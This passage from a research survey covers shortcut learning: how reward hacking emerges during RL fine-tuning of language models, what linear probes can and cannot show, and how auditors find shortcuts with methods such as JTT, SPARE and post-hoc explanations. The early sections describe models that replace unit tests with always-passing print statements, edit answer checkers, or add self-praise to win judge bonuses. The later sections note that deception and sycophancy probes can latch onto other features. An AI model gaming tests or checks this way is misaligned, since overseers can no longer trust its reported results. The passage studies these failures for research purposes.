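Reinforcement learning replaces the label with a reward. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by rewriting the tests meant to check a program. Here the core feature is a way of solving the task, and the hack is the shortcut. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended Lovering and colleagues' question to this kind of training and found that it favors features that are easier to extract.

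A model can learn a hack late in reinforcement learning because training can only reinforce responses that the model has already produced. In Waterbirds, by contrast, almost every batch contains many waterbirds on water backgrounds, so the network can learn the shortcut from the first step. Suppose one in a thousand of a language model's responses contains a working hack. A training step with 16 prompts and 16 responses to each has a 23% chance of including at least one hack, and the chance rises to 64% with 64 responses to each prompt.

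How strongly training reinforces a hack depends on how well the other responses do. A common method, GRPO, gives each response an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation cover the responses to the same prompt. If one response out of 16 succeeds by hacking and the rest fail, its advantage is 3.9. If eight others succeed honestly, it is only 0.9. The push toward hacking is therefore more than four times as strong on a problem that the model cannot solve.

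Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, observed an effect of this kind when they trained two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on medium and hard programming problems and allowed them to rewrite the function that tested their code. For about the first ten steps, many responses rewrote the tests, but the models' own programs failed the new tests. Between steps 10 and 25, the models mostly wrote honest solutions. From about step 25, they began replacing the tests with print statements that always passed, and soon most responses did this. The pattern appeared in both models and with five random seeds.

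The models thus tried to hack before they solved problems honestly, and succeeded at hacking afterward. They had still not become competent at solving problems when hacking began to succeed. Even with no access to the tests, the two models could solve only 15.2% and 6.8% of new problems of the same type by the end of training. When Wu and Tang switched to easier problems, one model kept solving them honestly and never returned to hacking, but the weaker one did. Wu and Tang also limited how many correct solutions could count toward each update. The lower the limit, the sooner both models began to hack successfully, which is good evidence that scarce reward for honest solutions makes models learn the shortcut sooner.

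A model may also never find the hack. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle and the file that checks the answer.

Models earned the same reward for changing the checker or the puzzle as for solving the puzzle. Under reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to hack, and the other six got better at solving the puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had not hacked and fine-tuned them before reinforcement learning on about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. About 1.2% of these solutions, or fewer than 200, were hacks that the filter had missed. Most of the models now started hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and two reached hacking rates of 80% to 90%. Honest performance levelled off or fell at about the same time. Llama-3.1-8B still hardly hacked. In a separate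 experiment with a fixed number of fine-tuning examples, a larger share of hacks generally made hacking start sooner. When a model starts hacking during reinforcement learning can therefore depend on what it learned in an earlier stage of training.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) dated the onset more precisely in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting the shortcut themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on instruction following (the VerInstruct dataset) and medical questions (HealthBench). One judge model scored the quality of each response, and another added a bonus if the response had a chosen trait, such as praising itself. They defined the onset as the training step at which both the bonus and the trait had become common, according to a range of thresholds.

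For the first 60 steps, before any hacking, they also calculated an odds ratio: the odds that a good response had the trait, divided by the odds that a poor one did. Hacking began in six of the eight runs:

| Dataset | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
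| VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

Traits associated with good responses took hold sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with those responses. The odds ratio between a trait and good responses therefore plays a similar role to correlation strength in labelled data. Its rank correlation with onset, the point when the trait took hold, is −0.83, but this is based on six runs. After onset, the total reward kept rising while the quality score levelled off or fell. Qwen3-4B could already follow instructions and answer medical questions before these runs began, so those skills came before the traits mainly because earlier training had supplied them.

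The step at which hacking takes over depends on how the model is trained. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, collected 325 training runs on programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. They define the onset as the first step at which at least half of the responses are hacks, which is a learning time with a threshold of 0.5. Models that hacked more often before training did not necessarily reach the onset sooner. The learning rate, the number of responses per prompt and the order of the problems all affected when it occurred. Starting with easy problems led to an earlier onset than many other orders did, possibly because the hard problems then came together later, when few honest solutions could compete with the hacks.

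Deng and colleagues used a simulator to help choose four orders, which delayed the onset of the hack by 97% on average compared with four standard orders. The onset also varied by chance. When they used five runs to predict the median onset of five other runs with identical settings, the average error was 24%. A single training curve is therefore weak evidence about when a hack will appear.

All these runs used models with at most 8 billion parameters and loopholes the experimenters left open, so the step counts don't apply to frontier models. The effect of scarce reward for honest solutions is more likely to apply. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that o4-mini, which is far more capable than the models they trained, occasionally cheated when it could not find a correct solution. More capable models can solve more problems honestly, which should delay hacking on those problems, but they may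 also find loopholes sooner.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested frontier and open models on series of ten word games in which the solution was hidden somewhere the model could find it. The models kept a memory from one game to the next and often played several games before discovering this hack. After using it once, a model almost always used it again. No weights changed between games, so the delay reflects exploration rather than training, but hacks that appear late in reinforcement learning have the same cause, because a model cannot repeat a hack until it has found one.

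## What can a probe recover at each stage of training?

Reward hacks appear in a model's responses, where people can count them. Features that are not visible in the output are harder to study, because researchers have to look for them in the activations, usually with a linear probe. The features that a probe can read and the features that the network relies on both change during training, but at different times.

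### One pair of features at four moments

Suppose a network trains from random weights on strings of +1s and −1s. The spurious feature is the value of one input, the core feature is a parity of several others, and the two agree on 90% of the training examples. Balanced tests at four moments would look roughly like this:

| Moment | Probe for the spurious feature | Probe for the core feature | What the output relies on |
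|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Nearly perfect | Chance | Neither feature |
| Shortcut phase | Nearly perfect | Close to chance | The spurious feature |
| Core phase | Still high | Rising | Increasingly the core feature |
| End of training | High or low, depending on correlation and optimiser | Nearly perfect | The core feature |

The top left entry comes from *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024), where a probe could read a single input from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The other entries follow the pattern that Qiu and colleagues measured on parities with unlimited fresh data. With a small dataset or a correlation closer to 1, training may end while the network is still in the shortcut phase.

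The probe for the spurious feature scores almost the same before training, when the network ignores the feature, as in the shortcut phase, when the network depends on it almost completely. This probe alone therefore cannot show when the network began to use the shortcut.

The starting scores also depend on the network and the layer. Hermann and Lampinen's decoders identified letters more than 60% of the time from an untrained AlexNet, but only about 25% of the time from an untrained ResNet-50. In AlexNet, the scores fell from one fully connected layer to the next. Training may change the activations less than one would expect. Networks trained on one task had activations more similar to an untrained network's than to those of networks trained on a different task. For a pretrained network, the scores for the core feature would often be high at every stage of training.

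### A high score shows presence, not reliance

A probe can score well on a feature even if the network's last layer gives zero weight to the activations the probe reads. To show that the network relies on the feature, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the output changes.

Lampinen and colleagues trained a network with a separate output for each of two features. They subtracted the activations predicted when one feature was absent from those predicted when it was present, then shifted the network's activations on every test example by positive or negative multiples of this difference. A large enough shift reversed the output for that feature on every example. It didn't affect the output for the other feature unless the shift was extremely large.

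*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes two limits of such interventions. Researchers can only intervene on directions they have already found, so the test can confirm that a known direction matters but can't rule out that others do too. A strong push along one direction can also mask the effects of others that normally contribute, which makes that direction look like the only mechanism.

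Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tried to detect harmful reliance from probes alone. Singh fine-tuned two language models with about a billion parameters, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to judge whether sentences were positive or negative. In one version of the data, negative sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". A third task used the overlap between two sentences' words as the shortcut in MultiNLI. Singh fitted one probe for the task label and one for the shortcut, with weights w_c and w_s, and measured the angle between them:

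entanglement = |w_c · w_s| / (‖w_c‖ ‖w_s‖)

Entanglement is 0 if the shortcut and sentiment directions are perpendicular and 1 if they lie on the same line. When 99% of the training sentences had the shortcut, probes could read the speaker label perfectly or almost perfectly, but its entanglement with sentiment was only 0.007 in Llama and 0.009 in Gemma. For capitals it was 0.28 and 0.23. Two random directions in Llama's 2,048 dimensions would average about 0.02, so capitals were clearly aligned with sentiment and the speaker label was not. With capitals as the shortcut, Llama was 30 points less accurate on sentences without the shortcut than on sentences with it, compared with 14 points for the speaker label.

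Singh concludes that a readable shortcut does harm when its direction lines up with the task. The results for word overlap make this less convincing, because its accuracy gaps (15.0 points in Llama and 13.0 in Gemma) were hardly larger than those for the speaker label (14.0 and 11.5). So a shortcut with low entanglement can still do harm, because the last layer can give weight to two perpendicular directions at once.

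Singh also penalized entanglement during training. Accuracy without the shortcut rose by 10.0 points in each of the four runs with capitals or word overlap, and fell by 0.2 points in both runs with speaker labels. Separate training runs rarely agree this closely, so other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the penalty.

### A low score does not show absence

In the shortcut phase, a probe for the core parity scores close to chance, but the activations may still contain the inputs that make up the parity. A more powerful probe could then combine them. A low score can also mean that the probe had too few examples, or that the feature is easier to read in another layer.

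A system can, in principle, use a feature at every step without any simple probe being able to find it. The 2025 paper by Lampinen and colleagues gives the example of homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step produces a new encrypted result that, if decrypted, would match the result of the ordinary computation at that point. The method is too slow for many practical uses, and there is no evidence that trained networks do anything like it.

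At the input to the last layer of a two-class network, a low score is more informative, because a linear probe could always copy that layer's weights. With both quantities measured as correlations on balanced data,

best possible decodability of f ≥ reliance on f

If the best linear probe on the last hidden layer has a correlation of 0.2 with the core feature, the network's reliance on that feature cannot exceed 0.2. A high correlation, however, doesn't show that the network relies on the feature. The limit doesn't apply to probes on earlier layers, because later layers can still transform the representation. It also doesn't cover features that matter only in combination with others. For example, changing either input to an exclusive-or always changes the answer, but each input matches the answer only half the time.

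### Features that are learned equally well but take up unequal space

Even a feature that a network computes perfectly can be weakly represented in its activations. Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to output several independent features, each through its own output, so a network could not use one feature in place of another. In their simplest experiment, a four-layer network took 32 bits as input. The easy feature was the value of one bit, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one more slowly, but by the end of training it computed both perfectly on new examples.

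They then reversed the usual direction of a probe and predicted the activations from the feature. With z(x) as the activations after subtracting their mean, and W as the best linear prediction from the feature's value,

variance explained by f = 1 − E‖z(x) − W f(x)‖² / E‖z(x)‖²

In the layer just before the output, the easy feature explained more than 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. The last layer converted the activations into a yes or no for both features, so the difference does not come from how the network uses them at that point. The easy feature's share also kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest.

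The easy feature was both simpler and learned earlier, and either property could explain its larger share. To separate them, the researchers trained a network on the hard feature alone until the network learned it, then added the easy one. The gap narrowed, but the easy feature still had the larger share.

Some of the remaining gap arises because the measure counts only the variance that follows a hard feature's final value. A network can compute "exactly one of A and B" as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these methods produce different patterns in the activations. The researchers therefore also counted all the variance that followed any pattern of the bits relevant to the hard feature. The gap remained large with ordinary training, but it disappeared when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some cases the hard feature came out slightly ahead.

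A feature present in 10% of examples also explained less variance than an equally difficult one present in 50%. The researchers suggest that common features receive more updates and are learned earlier, but part of the gap comes from how variance is calculated. A yes-or-no feature with frequency p contributes variance in proportion to p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for the rare feature and 0.25 for the common one. If both shifted the activations by the same distance, the rare one would still explain only 36% as much variance.

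Similar biases appeared in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. When a transformer produced the values of several features one after another, the earlier ones generally accounted for more of the variance near the output. Features with many possible values, such as which noun was the subject of a sentence, accounted for more than features with two values, such as whether that noun was plural.

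There were also exceptions. When networks had to report the colour, shape and texture of a single object, colour dominated in convolutional networks without residual connections (links that let a signal skip layers). Shape dominated in ResNets, which have these connections, even though both kinds of network learned colour fastest and shape slowest. In the simple networks, training with Adam and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, eventually gave the hard feature a slight lead. Learning order thus affects the activations, but a researcher cannot use a feature's share of the variance to infer when the network learned it.

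### What methods that look for large components miss

A labelled probe can find a faint feature because it is trained on labels for that feature. Methods without labels usually start from whatever varies most. Principal component analysis, for example, keeps only the few directions with the most variance. When Lampinen and colleagues kept two components of their network's activations, the network still classified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was at chance until they kept at least four. A plot of the top two components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and hardly any sign of the hard feature. Training the network on additional easy features pushed the hard feature into components with even less variance.

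Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Representational similarity analysis measures how far two networks agree on which inputs are alike. By this measure, two networks that both computed hard features looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones. Two checkpoints of one network could therefore look almost identical even if the network learned the core feature after the first and before the second.

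Giving every dimension equal weight, regardless of its variance, would not solve the problem. In a network with two yes-or-no outputs, at most two dimensions of the last layer's input can affect the answers, so equal weighting would mostly pick up noise.

Sparse autoencoders are likely to have a similar bias, because they learn to reconstruct activations with as little squared error as possible. If one feature explains 50% of the variance and another explains 5%, leaving out the second adds a tenth as much error as leaving out the first. Lampinen and colleagues make this argument but don't test it on an autoencoder.

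An autoencoder's random starting weights also affect which features it finds. Paulo and Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only these weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one to maximize the pairs' overall similarity. A feature counted as shared if its input and output vectors both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On one layer of Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders with 131,000 components each shared only 30% of their features.

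In a smaller test on Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 components, the figure was 42%. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the others. Many of the unmatched features were hard to explain, but some were clear, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

The overlap was higher than 30% for smaller autoencoders and for those that used an older design with ReLU units and a penalty on total activity. Longer training also increased it. If researchers train a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint, an overlap of 42% means that more than half of the features would seem to vanish from one autoencoder to the next even if the network had not changed. A fair comparison needs at least two autoencoders at the same checkpoint, to show how many features disappear by chance.

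### When the probe's own data contain a shortcut

A probe can also learn a shortcut of its own. Suppose someone trains a probe to detect sycophancy in a language model, and every sycophantic reply in the training set answers a user looking for approval. The probe may learn to recognise that kind of user instead.

A simple model shows which feature such a probe will follow. Let two features A and B take the values +1 and −1, and let them shift the activations by vectors a and b:

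z = m + A·a + B·b

If A and B always agree in the training data, the two classes have means m + a + b and m − a − b, and a basic probe points along the difference between them, which is the direction a + b. On a new example with A = +1 and B = −1, its score relative to the midpoint is proportional to

(a + b) · (a − b) = ‖a‖² − ‖b‖²

The probe therefore relies more on the feature with the longer vector. For a balanced feature, the squared length is proportional to the variance it explains, so the probe relies much more on a feature that explains 50% of the variance than on one that explains 5%, even if the network computes both perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues observed this kind of bias when they trained new classifiers on their networks' activations. When the easy and hard features were both strong and equally good predictors of the new label, the classifiers relied much more on the easy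 one.

A 2026 study tested which of two text features a classifier uses when both predict the label in training. It used Qwen3-1.7B, an open language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and compared fine-tuned models with linear probes on the frozen model's activations. In one test, the training set contained only Spanish passages with code and English passages of prose. The test passages were Spanish prose and English code, which show whether the classifier uses language or the presence of code. A fine-tuned model used language. The study covered 37 features, which gave 663 usable pairs. It trained on each pair matched both ways, such as Spanish with code and then Spanish with prose, for a total of 1,326 tests.

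The researcher gave each feature a single number, its strength s, chosen so that

average log-odds in favour of A over B ≈ s_A − s_B

Chess ratings work the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. Strengths fitted to all pairs but one predicted the winner of the remaining pair 96.5% of the time for probes and 92.4% for fine-tuned models. As the simple model suggests, a feature's strength for a probe closely followed how far the feature shifted the average activations. This relationship was much looser for fine-tuned models.

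The strongest features included the language of the passage and leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits. Deception, sycophancy, harmful advice and an AI's references to itself were among the weakest. The probe averaged activations over the whole passage, which gives a feature that alters every word an advantage over one that appears in a single false claim. This may explain part of the gap, but it cannot be the main reason. When the researcher made weak features more extreme, for instance by making every sentence of a passage false, probes moved toward them by only 0.22 nats on average, while most contests were decided by 5 to 20 nats. Only one of the 663 probe contests had a different winner. Fine-tuned models moved by 3.7 nats on average, enough to change the winner of many close contests.

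Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved fine-tuned models toward it but hardly moved probes, because the instruction barely changed how the model encoded the passage. Adding data worked better. When the training set also included one of the two missing combinations, labelled by the weaker feature, classifiers labelled the remaining combination correctly in 69% of cases. They mostly failed when the two features' strengths differed by more than about 12.7 nats, and these failures were concentrated in behaviours such as lying. A few counterexamples may therefore not be enough to make a deception probe detect deception.

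The ranking of features for probes was almost the same in four other models, with rank correlations of 0.98 to 0.99. In a much larger model, with 27 billion parameters, harmful advice became more competitive under fine-tuning. The author's main worry is the data generation, in which language models wrote and checked most of the passages. An AI system also carried out much of the work, and the author spot-checked the results without reviewing the code in detail. The author thinks at least one conclusion is probably wrong, but puts the chance that the overall story is right at about 80%.

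Feature strength also doesn't measure when the model learned a feature. The probes test a finished model, and the contests show which of two features a classifier uses when its data cannot separate them. Language might be stronger than deception because the model learned it earlier, because it affects more words, or both. Testing this would require running the same contests at many checkpoints.

### Which layers contain the shortcut

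A network's last layer resembles a probe trained on correlated data, so the strength of each feature in the layers below should affect which one the last layer uses. Tsoy and Konstantinov provide evidence for this in image networks. They divided each network into six blocks, the last being the final linear layer, and trained some blocks on clean images and others on skewed ones. The spurious feature did not predict the label in the clean images, but for the skewed set they replaced 127 of every 128 images with versions where it matched the label. All the blocks trained at the same time, so each could adapt to the others.

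They tested every combination on clean images and calculated two costs:

encoding = error with all blocks skewed − error with early blocks clean and later blocks skewed

forgetting = error with early blocks skewed and later blocks clean − error with all blocks clean

Encoding measures how much the early blocks lead the later ones to use the shortcut. Forgetting measures how much information about the core feature the early blocks fail to pass on.

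On Waterbirds, a pretrained ResNet-18 had an error rate of 2.1% after training on clean images and 18.2% after training on skewed images, in which the background nearly always matched the bird. Almost all of the extra error disappeared when only the last layer was trained on skewed images. That layer still classified by the bird, presumably because the clean-trained blocks below it represented the bird much more strongly than the background. When the blocks were instead trained on skewed images and the last layer on clean ones, about a third of the extra error remained, for an error rate of roughly 7.5%. The skewed blocks had therefore kept most of the information about the bird, which is why retraining the last layer can recover it.

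The blocks that encoded the shortcut differed between datasets. For ResNet-18, each block's share of the extra error was:

| Shortcut | Encoding, blocks 1–3 | Encoding, block 4 | Encoding, block 5 | Encoding, last layer | Forgetting, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly visible digit in the corner of CIFAR-10 photographs | 39% | 46% | 16% | 0% | 76% |
| Background in Waterbirds | 37% | 27% | 35% | 0% | 67% |
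| Gender in CelebA | 7% | 23% | 65% | 6% | 80% |

The digit affected the network mostly through its early and middle blocks, while gender, which takes more processing to recognise, affected it mainly through block 5. The location of encoding also depended on architecture. In a small vision transformer, blocks 2 and 3 accounted for about 80% of the digit's encoding. Dataset and architecture together explained more than 80% of the variation in location. No single block produced the whole effect in any of these networks, and the contributions of blocks tested one at a time usually did not add up to 100%, so the blocks must interact.

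These shares measure each block's effect on errors, which may not match how well a probe can decode the background from that block. The shares still show why probing the same layer in every network is risky. In a ResNet-18, more than a third of the encoding of a background happens by the end of block 3, but almost all of the encoding of gender happens later.

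## When in training can an audit find a shortcut?

An auditor has to choose a checkpoint as well as a layer. Early in training, the auditor can use a network's mistakes to find examples that lack the shortcut, but only if the network learned the shortcut well before the core feature. By the end of training those mistakes may have disappeared, in which case the auditor has to look for the shortcut in explanations of the output or in the activations.

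### Early mistakes as group labels

Suppose nobody has recorded which Waterbirds pictures have a mismatched background. A network that has learned only the background will misclassify the 240 pictures where the background suggests the wrong label, so its mistakes identify the minority group. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, built a training method called JTT on this idea:

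1. Train a network in the ordinary way, but stop after T epochs.
2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies into an error set E.
3. Make a new training set with u copies of each example in E and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a second network on the new set.

The second network therefore minimises

u · Σ (loss on examples in E) + Σ (loss on all other examples)

The table gives accuracy on the worst group. Group DRO (Sagawa et al.) directly minimises the loss of the worst group and requires a group label for every training example.

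| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

On average, JTT closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO. CivilComments is weaker evidence about shortcuts than the other datasets, because balancing the labels alone works about as well there as group DRO.

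Even on Waterbirds, more than half of the pictures in the error set were not minority examples, because their background matched the bird. The set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, and these made up 19.1% of it, so it had about 257 pictures. Based on the rates that Liu and colleagues report for the other groups, about 69 of the pictures were landbirds on water and 136 were waterbirds on water. This is probably because waterbirds are rare in the training data, so an early network tends to get them wrong on either background.

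These extra pictures were useful for training. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing every picture in the error set with another from the same group barely changed that accuracy (86%), so JTT depends on the mix of groups rather than on the particular pictures. But an auditor who assumed that every picture in the error set had a mismatched background would be wrong about most of them.

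The stopping time T also matters. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was high when the first network trained for 40 to 60 epochs and lower when it trained for less or more. A network that stops too early makes many mistakes unrelated to the background, and one that stops too late has begun to fit the minority pictures. Mistakes from later in training were also less useful in another experiment. Replacing the error set with the second network's own mistakes every 10 epochs gave a worst-group accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 88.6% when it was replaced every 50.

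Liu and colleagues chose T and u using a validation set with group labels. When they chose them by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy was only 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA. A few labels can be enough, since JTT still reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with 119 labelled validation pictures, although it dropped to 76.0% with half as many. Someone still has to suspect the shortcut before they can assign the labels.

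### Clustering the early outputs

SPARE, the method that Yang and colleagues derived from their theory of early training, uses the network's outputs instead of its mistakes. If the network learns the shortcut first, its outputs for the majority and minority examples of a class move apart. SPARE has four steps:

1. Train for one or two epochs if the network is pretrained, or for somewhat longer if it starts from random weights.
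2. Within each class, cluster the examples by the network's output. Choose the number of clusters with a silhouette score, which measures how much closer the examples are to their own cluster than to the next one.
3. Give each example a weight of one divided by the size of its cluster, raised to a power that depends on the silhouette score.
4. Train on batches drawn at random according to these weights.

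If a class splits into clusters of 950 and 50 examples, then with a power of 1, each cluster supplies half of the examples drawn from that class. With a power of 2, the small cluster supplies 19 times as many as the large one. Clustering each class separately should also prevent a rare label from filling the smaller cluster, the way waterbirds filled JTT's error set.

Yang and colleagues compared worst-group accuracy on four image datasets. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell city cars from country cars, and the two shortcuts are the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

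| Dataset | Ordinary training | JTT | SPARE | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored-MNIST | 0.0% | 74.5% | 83.0% | 78.5% |
| Waterbirds | 62.6% | 83.1% | 91.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA | 47.7% | 81.5% | 90.3% | 88.9% |
| UrbanCars | 28.4% | 55.8% | 76.9% | 75.2% |

SPARE did better than group DRO on all four datasets without using group labels for the training examples. Its lead over JTT comes only partly from identifying the minority better. Combining SPARE's clusters with JTT's way of copying examples gave a worst-group accuracy of 86.2% on Waterbirds. This is 5.4 points below SPARE and 3.1 points above JTT, and the gap with JTT is within the variation between runs.

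On UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts, training JTT's first network for one more epoch changed which shortcut JTT mainly removed. When that network was stopped after one epoch, accuracy was 8.1 points lower on cars with an unusual background and 13.3 points lower on cars with an unusual object. After two epochs, the gaps were 23.3 and 5.3 points. In both cases, the gap was at least 40 points when the background and object were both unusual. SPARE left a smaller gap, but its size is unclear because one table in the paper gives 8.9 points, while the accuracies in another imply about 20.

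SPARE can also help find a shortcut that nobody suspected. In the Restricted ImageNet experiment, Yang and colleagues looked at the clusters after epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8, focusing on those with the most misclassified images. This led them to the green leaves behind the insects. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand and found that SPARE had identified 92.8% of the minority, compared with 82.6% for JTT. Retraining with SPARE raised accuracy on the minority of frog images from 80.8% to 92.3%. Those percentages fit a test group of only 26 images, which would mean three more images classified correctly. The discovery of the leaves is stronger evidence for the method than this gain in accuracy.

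Fazla and Hashemi average each example's loss over a whole training run instead of relying on a single checkpoint. They train a first network and repeatedly give more weight to the examples with the lowest loss, which strengthens its reliance on the shortcut. Examples with a high average loss probably lack the shortcut. They then train a second network to correct the first and use its losses to measure how difficult each example's core feature is.

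They used both scores to select a tenth of the training data and trained an ordinary network on it. Worst-group accuracy was 91.9% on Waterbirds and 83.4% on Colored-MNIST, compared with 81.2% and 56.6% for label-balanced training on all the data. A tenth of Waterbirds is about 480 pictures, enough to include the entire minority and an equal number of majority pictures. The method requires the first network to learn the shortcut before the core feature.

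### When no early checkpoint separates the groups

Qiu and colleagues tested what happens without that head start. They paused training after every epoch, used JTT and SPARE to predict which examples were in the minority, and compared the prediction A with the true minority B using the Jaccard score:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The score is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have no examples in common. For a method that uses mistakes, it follows from the network's accuracy on the training data. With majority accuracy a, minority accuracy b and correlation strength λ,

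J = (1 − λ)(1 − b) / [ (1 − λ) + λ(1 − a) ]

Some invented accuracies at λ = 0.9 show how the score depends on the moment:

| What the network has learned | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the shortcut | 99% | 3% | 0.89 |
| Part of both features | 85% | 40% | 0.26 |
| The core feature, or the minority examples by heart | 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The score can exceed 0.5 only if the network misclassifies more than half of the minority and less than (1 − λ)/λ of the majority. That limit on majority errors is 11% at λ = 0.9 and 5.3% at λ = 0.95. The network must therefore have almost finished learning the shortcut when it has learned little of the core feature, which requires a clear gap between the two learning times.

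JTT and SPARE identified the minority group well on parities and benchmarks that resemble them. On the harder staircase task, where the network learns both features together, the score stayed below 0.5 at every epoch, as it did on the Domino images of cats and dogs. SPARE doesn't use the network's mistakes, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly, but its clusters also depend on the two groups having different outputs.

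A method with a low score can still be useful. By the estimates above, JTT's error set on Waterbirds shared about 118 pictures with the true minority, out of 379 in the two sets combined, for a score of about 0.31. Retraining on that error set still raised worst-group accuracy by 14 points. Low accuracy after retraining is better evidence that a method failed. Even with the best prediction from any epoch, worst-group accuracy was 42% on the staircases and 53% on the Domino images.

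Qiu and colleagues also report the core correlation after retraining with four debiasing methods. On the staircases, the correlation was 0.56 with ordinary training and at most 0.28 with any of the four. On the Domino images, it fell from 0.375 to 0.15 or less. The methods probably gave extra weight to examples that were difficult for other reasons, and so made the core feature harder to learn.

The same problem can affect real datasets. Qiu and colleagues found that the predicted groups matched the true ones poorly on every one they tested. JTT's results on MultiNLI may explain why. Its error set contained 67.1% of the worst group, but that group made up only 2.2% of the set, which means the set covered about 30% of the training data. A person searching it for a common feature would have found mostly ordinary examples.

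### Explanations of a finished network

Auditors often receive only the finished network, without its early checkpoints. They can then try explanation methods, which are supposed to show what a prediction depends on. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three kinds:

- **Feature attribution** produces a heatmap of the pixels that supposedly mattered most.
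- **Concept activation** tests whether a class depends on a concept that the auditor supplies, such as stripes.
- **Training point ranking** lists the training examples that most affected a prediction.

The researchers added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class of images. The tasks were to estimate age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. To test whether a network relied on the added signal, they put it on images that lacked it and counted how often the prediction changed to the associated class. They called a network spurious if this happened more than 85% of the time, and normal if it happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

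When the auditor knew what to look for, heatmaps could show reliance on the tag. On the hand X-rays, heatmaps from four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag. But heatmaps from a normal network, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a bright spot on the tag is weak evidence that the network uses it. The blurred background was hard to detect even for an auditor who knew about it.

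Concept activation produced fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, they could not tell spurious and normal networks apart. Training point ranking required the auditor to choose a test image that contained the signal. So all three methods worked best for confirming a suspicion, and an auditor with only untagged X-rays would have little reason to suspect a tag.

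The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told some participants about possible spurious signals. The median answers were:

| Explanation | Normal network, not told | Spurious network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
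| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who were warned and saw concept activation tended to reject the spurious network. Without a warning, people who saw an explanation were slightly more cautious about that network than people who saw none, but those shown training examples were just as cautious about the normal network. Only about half of the participants had trained a model, so specialists might do better, but they would still need the right concept or image to test.

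### When the planted features are not the learned ones

Adebayo and colleagues checked what their networks relied on before they judged the explanations. This step is essential because a network can fit a dataset perfectly without using every feature the dataset's designers planted. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an example in which objects in the centre of an image and at its edge were both relevant to the label. A trained network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge.

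An auditor who assumed that the network used all the planted objects would think a correct heatmap was wrong because it left out the centre, and would accept one that highlighted everything. The auditor could not have detected this mistake from test accuracy if the test images had the same design. The network may have learned the edge objects first and then had little error left to drive further learning, but Zhang and colleagues do not report when it learned them.

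Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting a network's weights by hand. One of their networks identifies the most common colour in an image by counting pixels. To detect the colour (R, G, B), it computes

C(r, g, b) = ReLU( I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2 )

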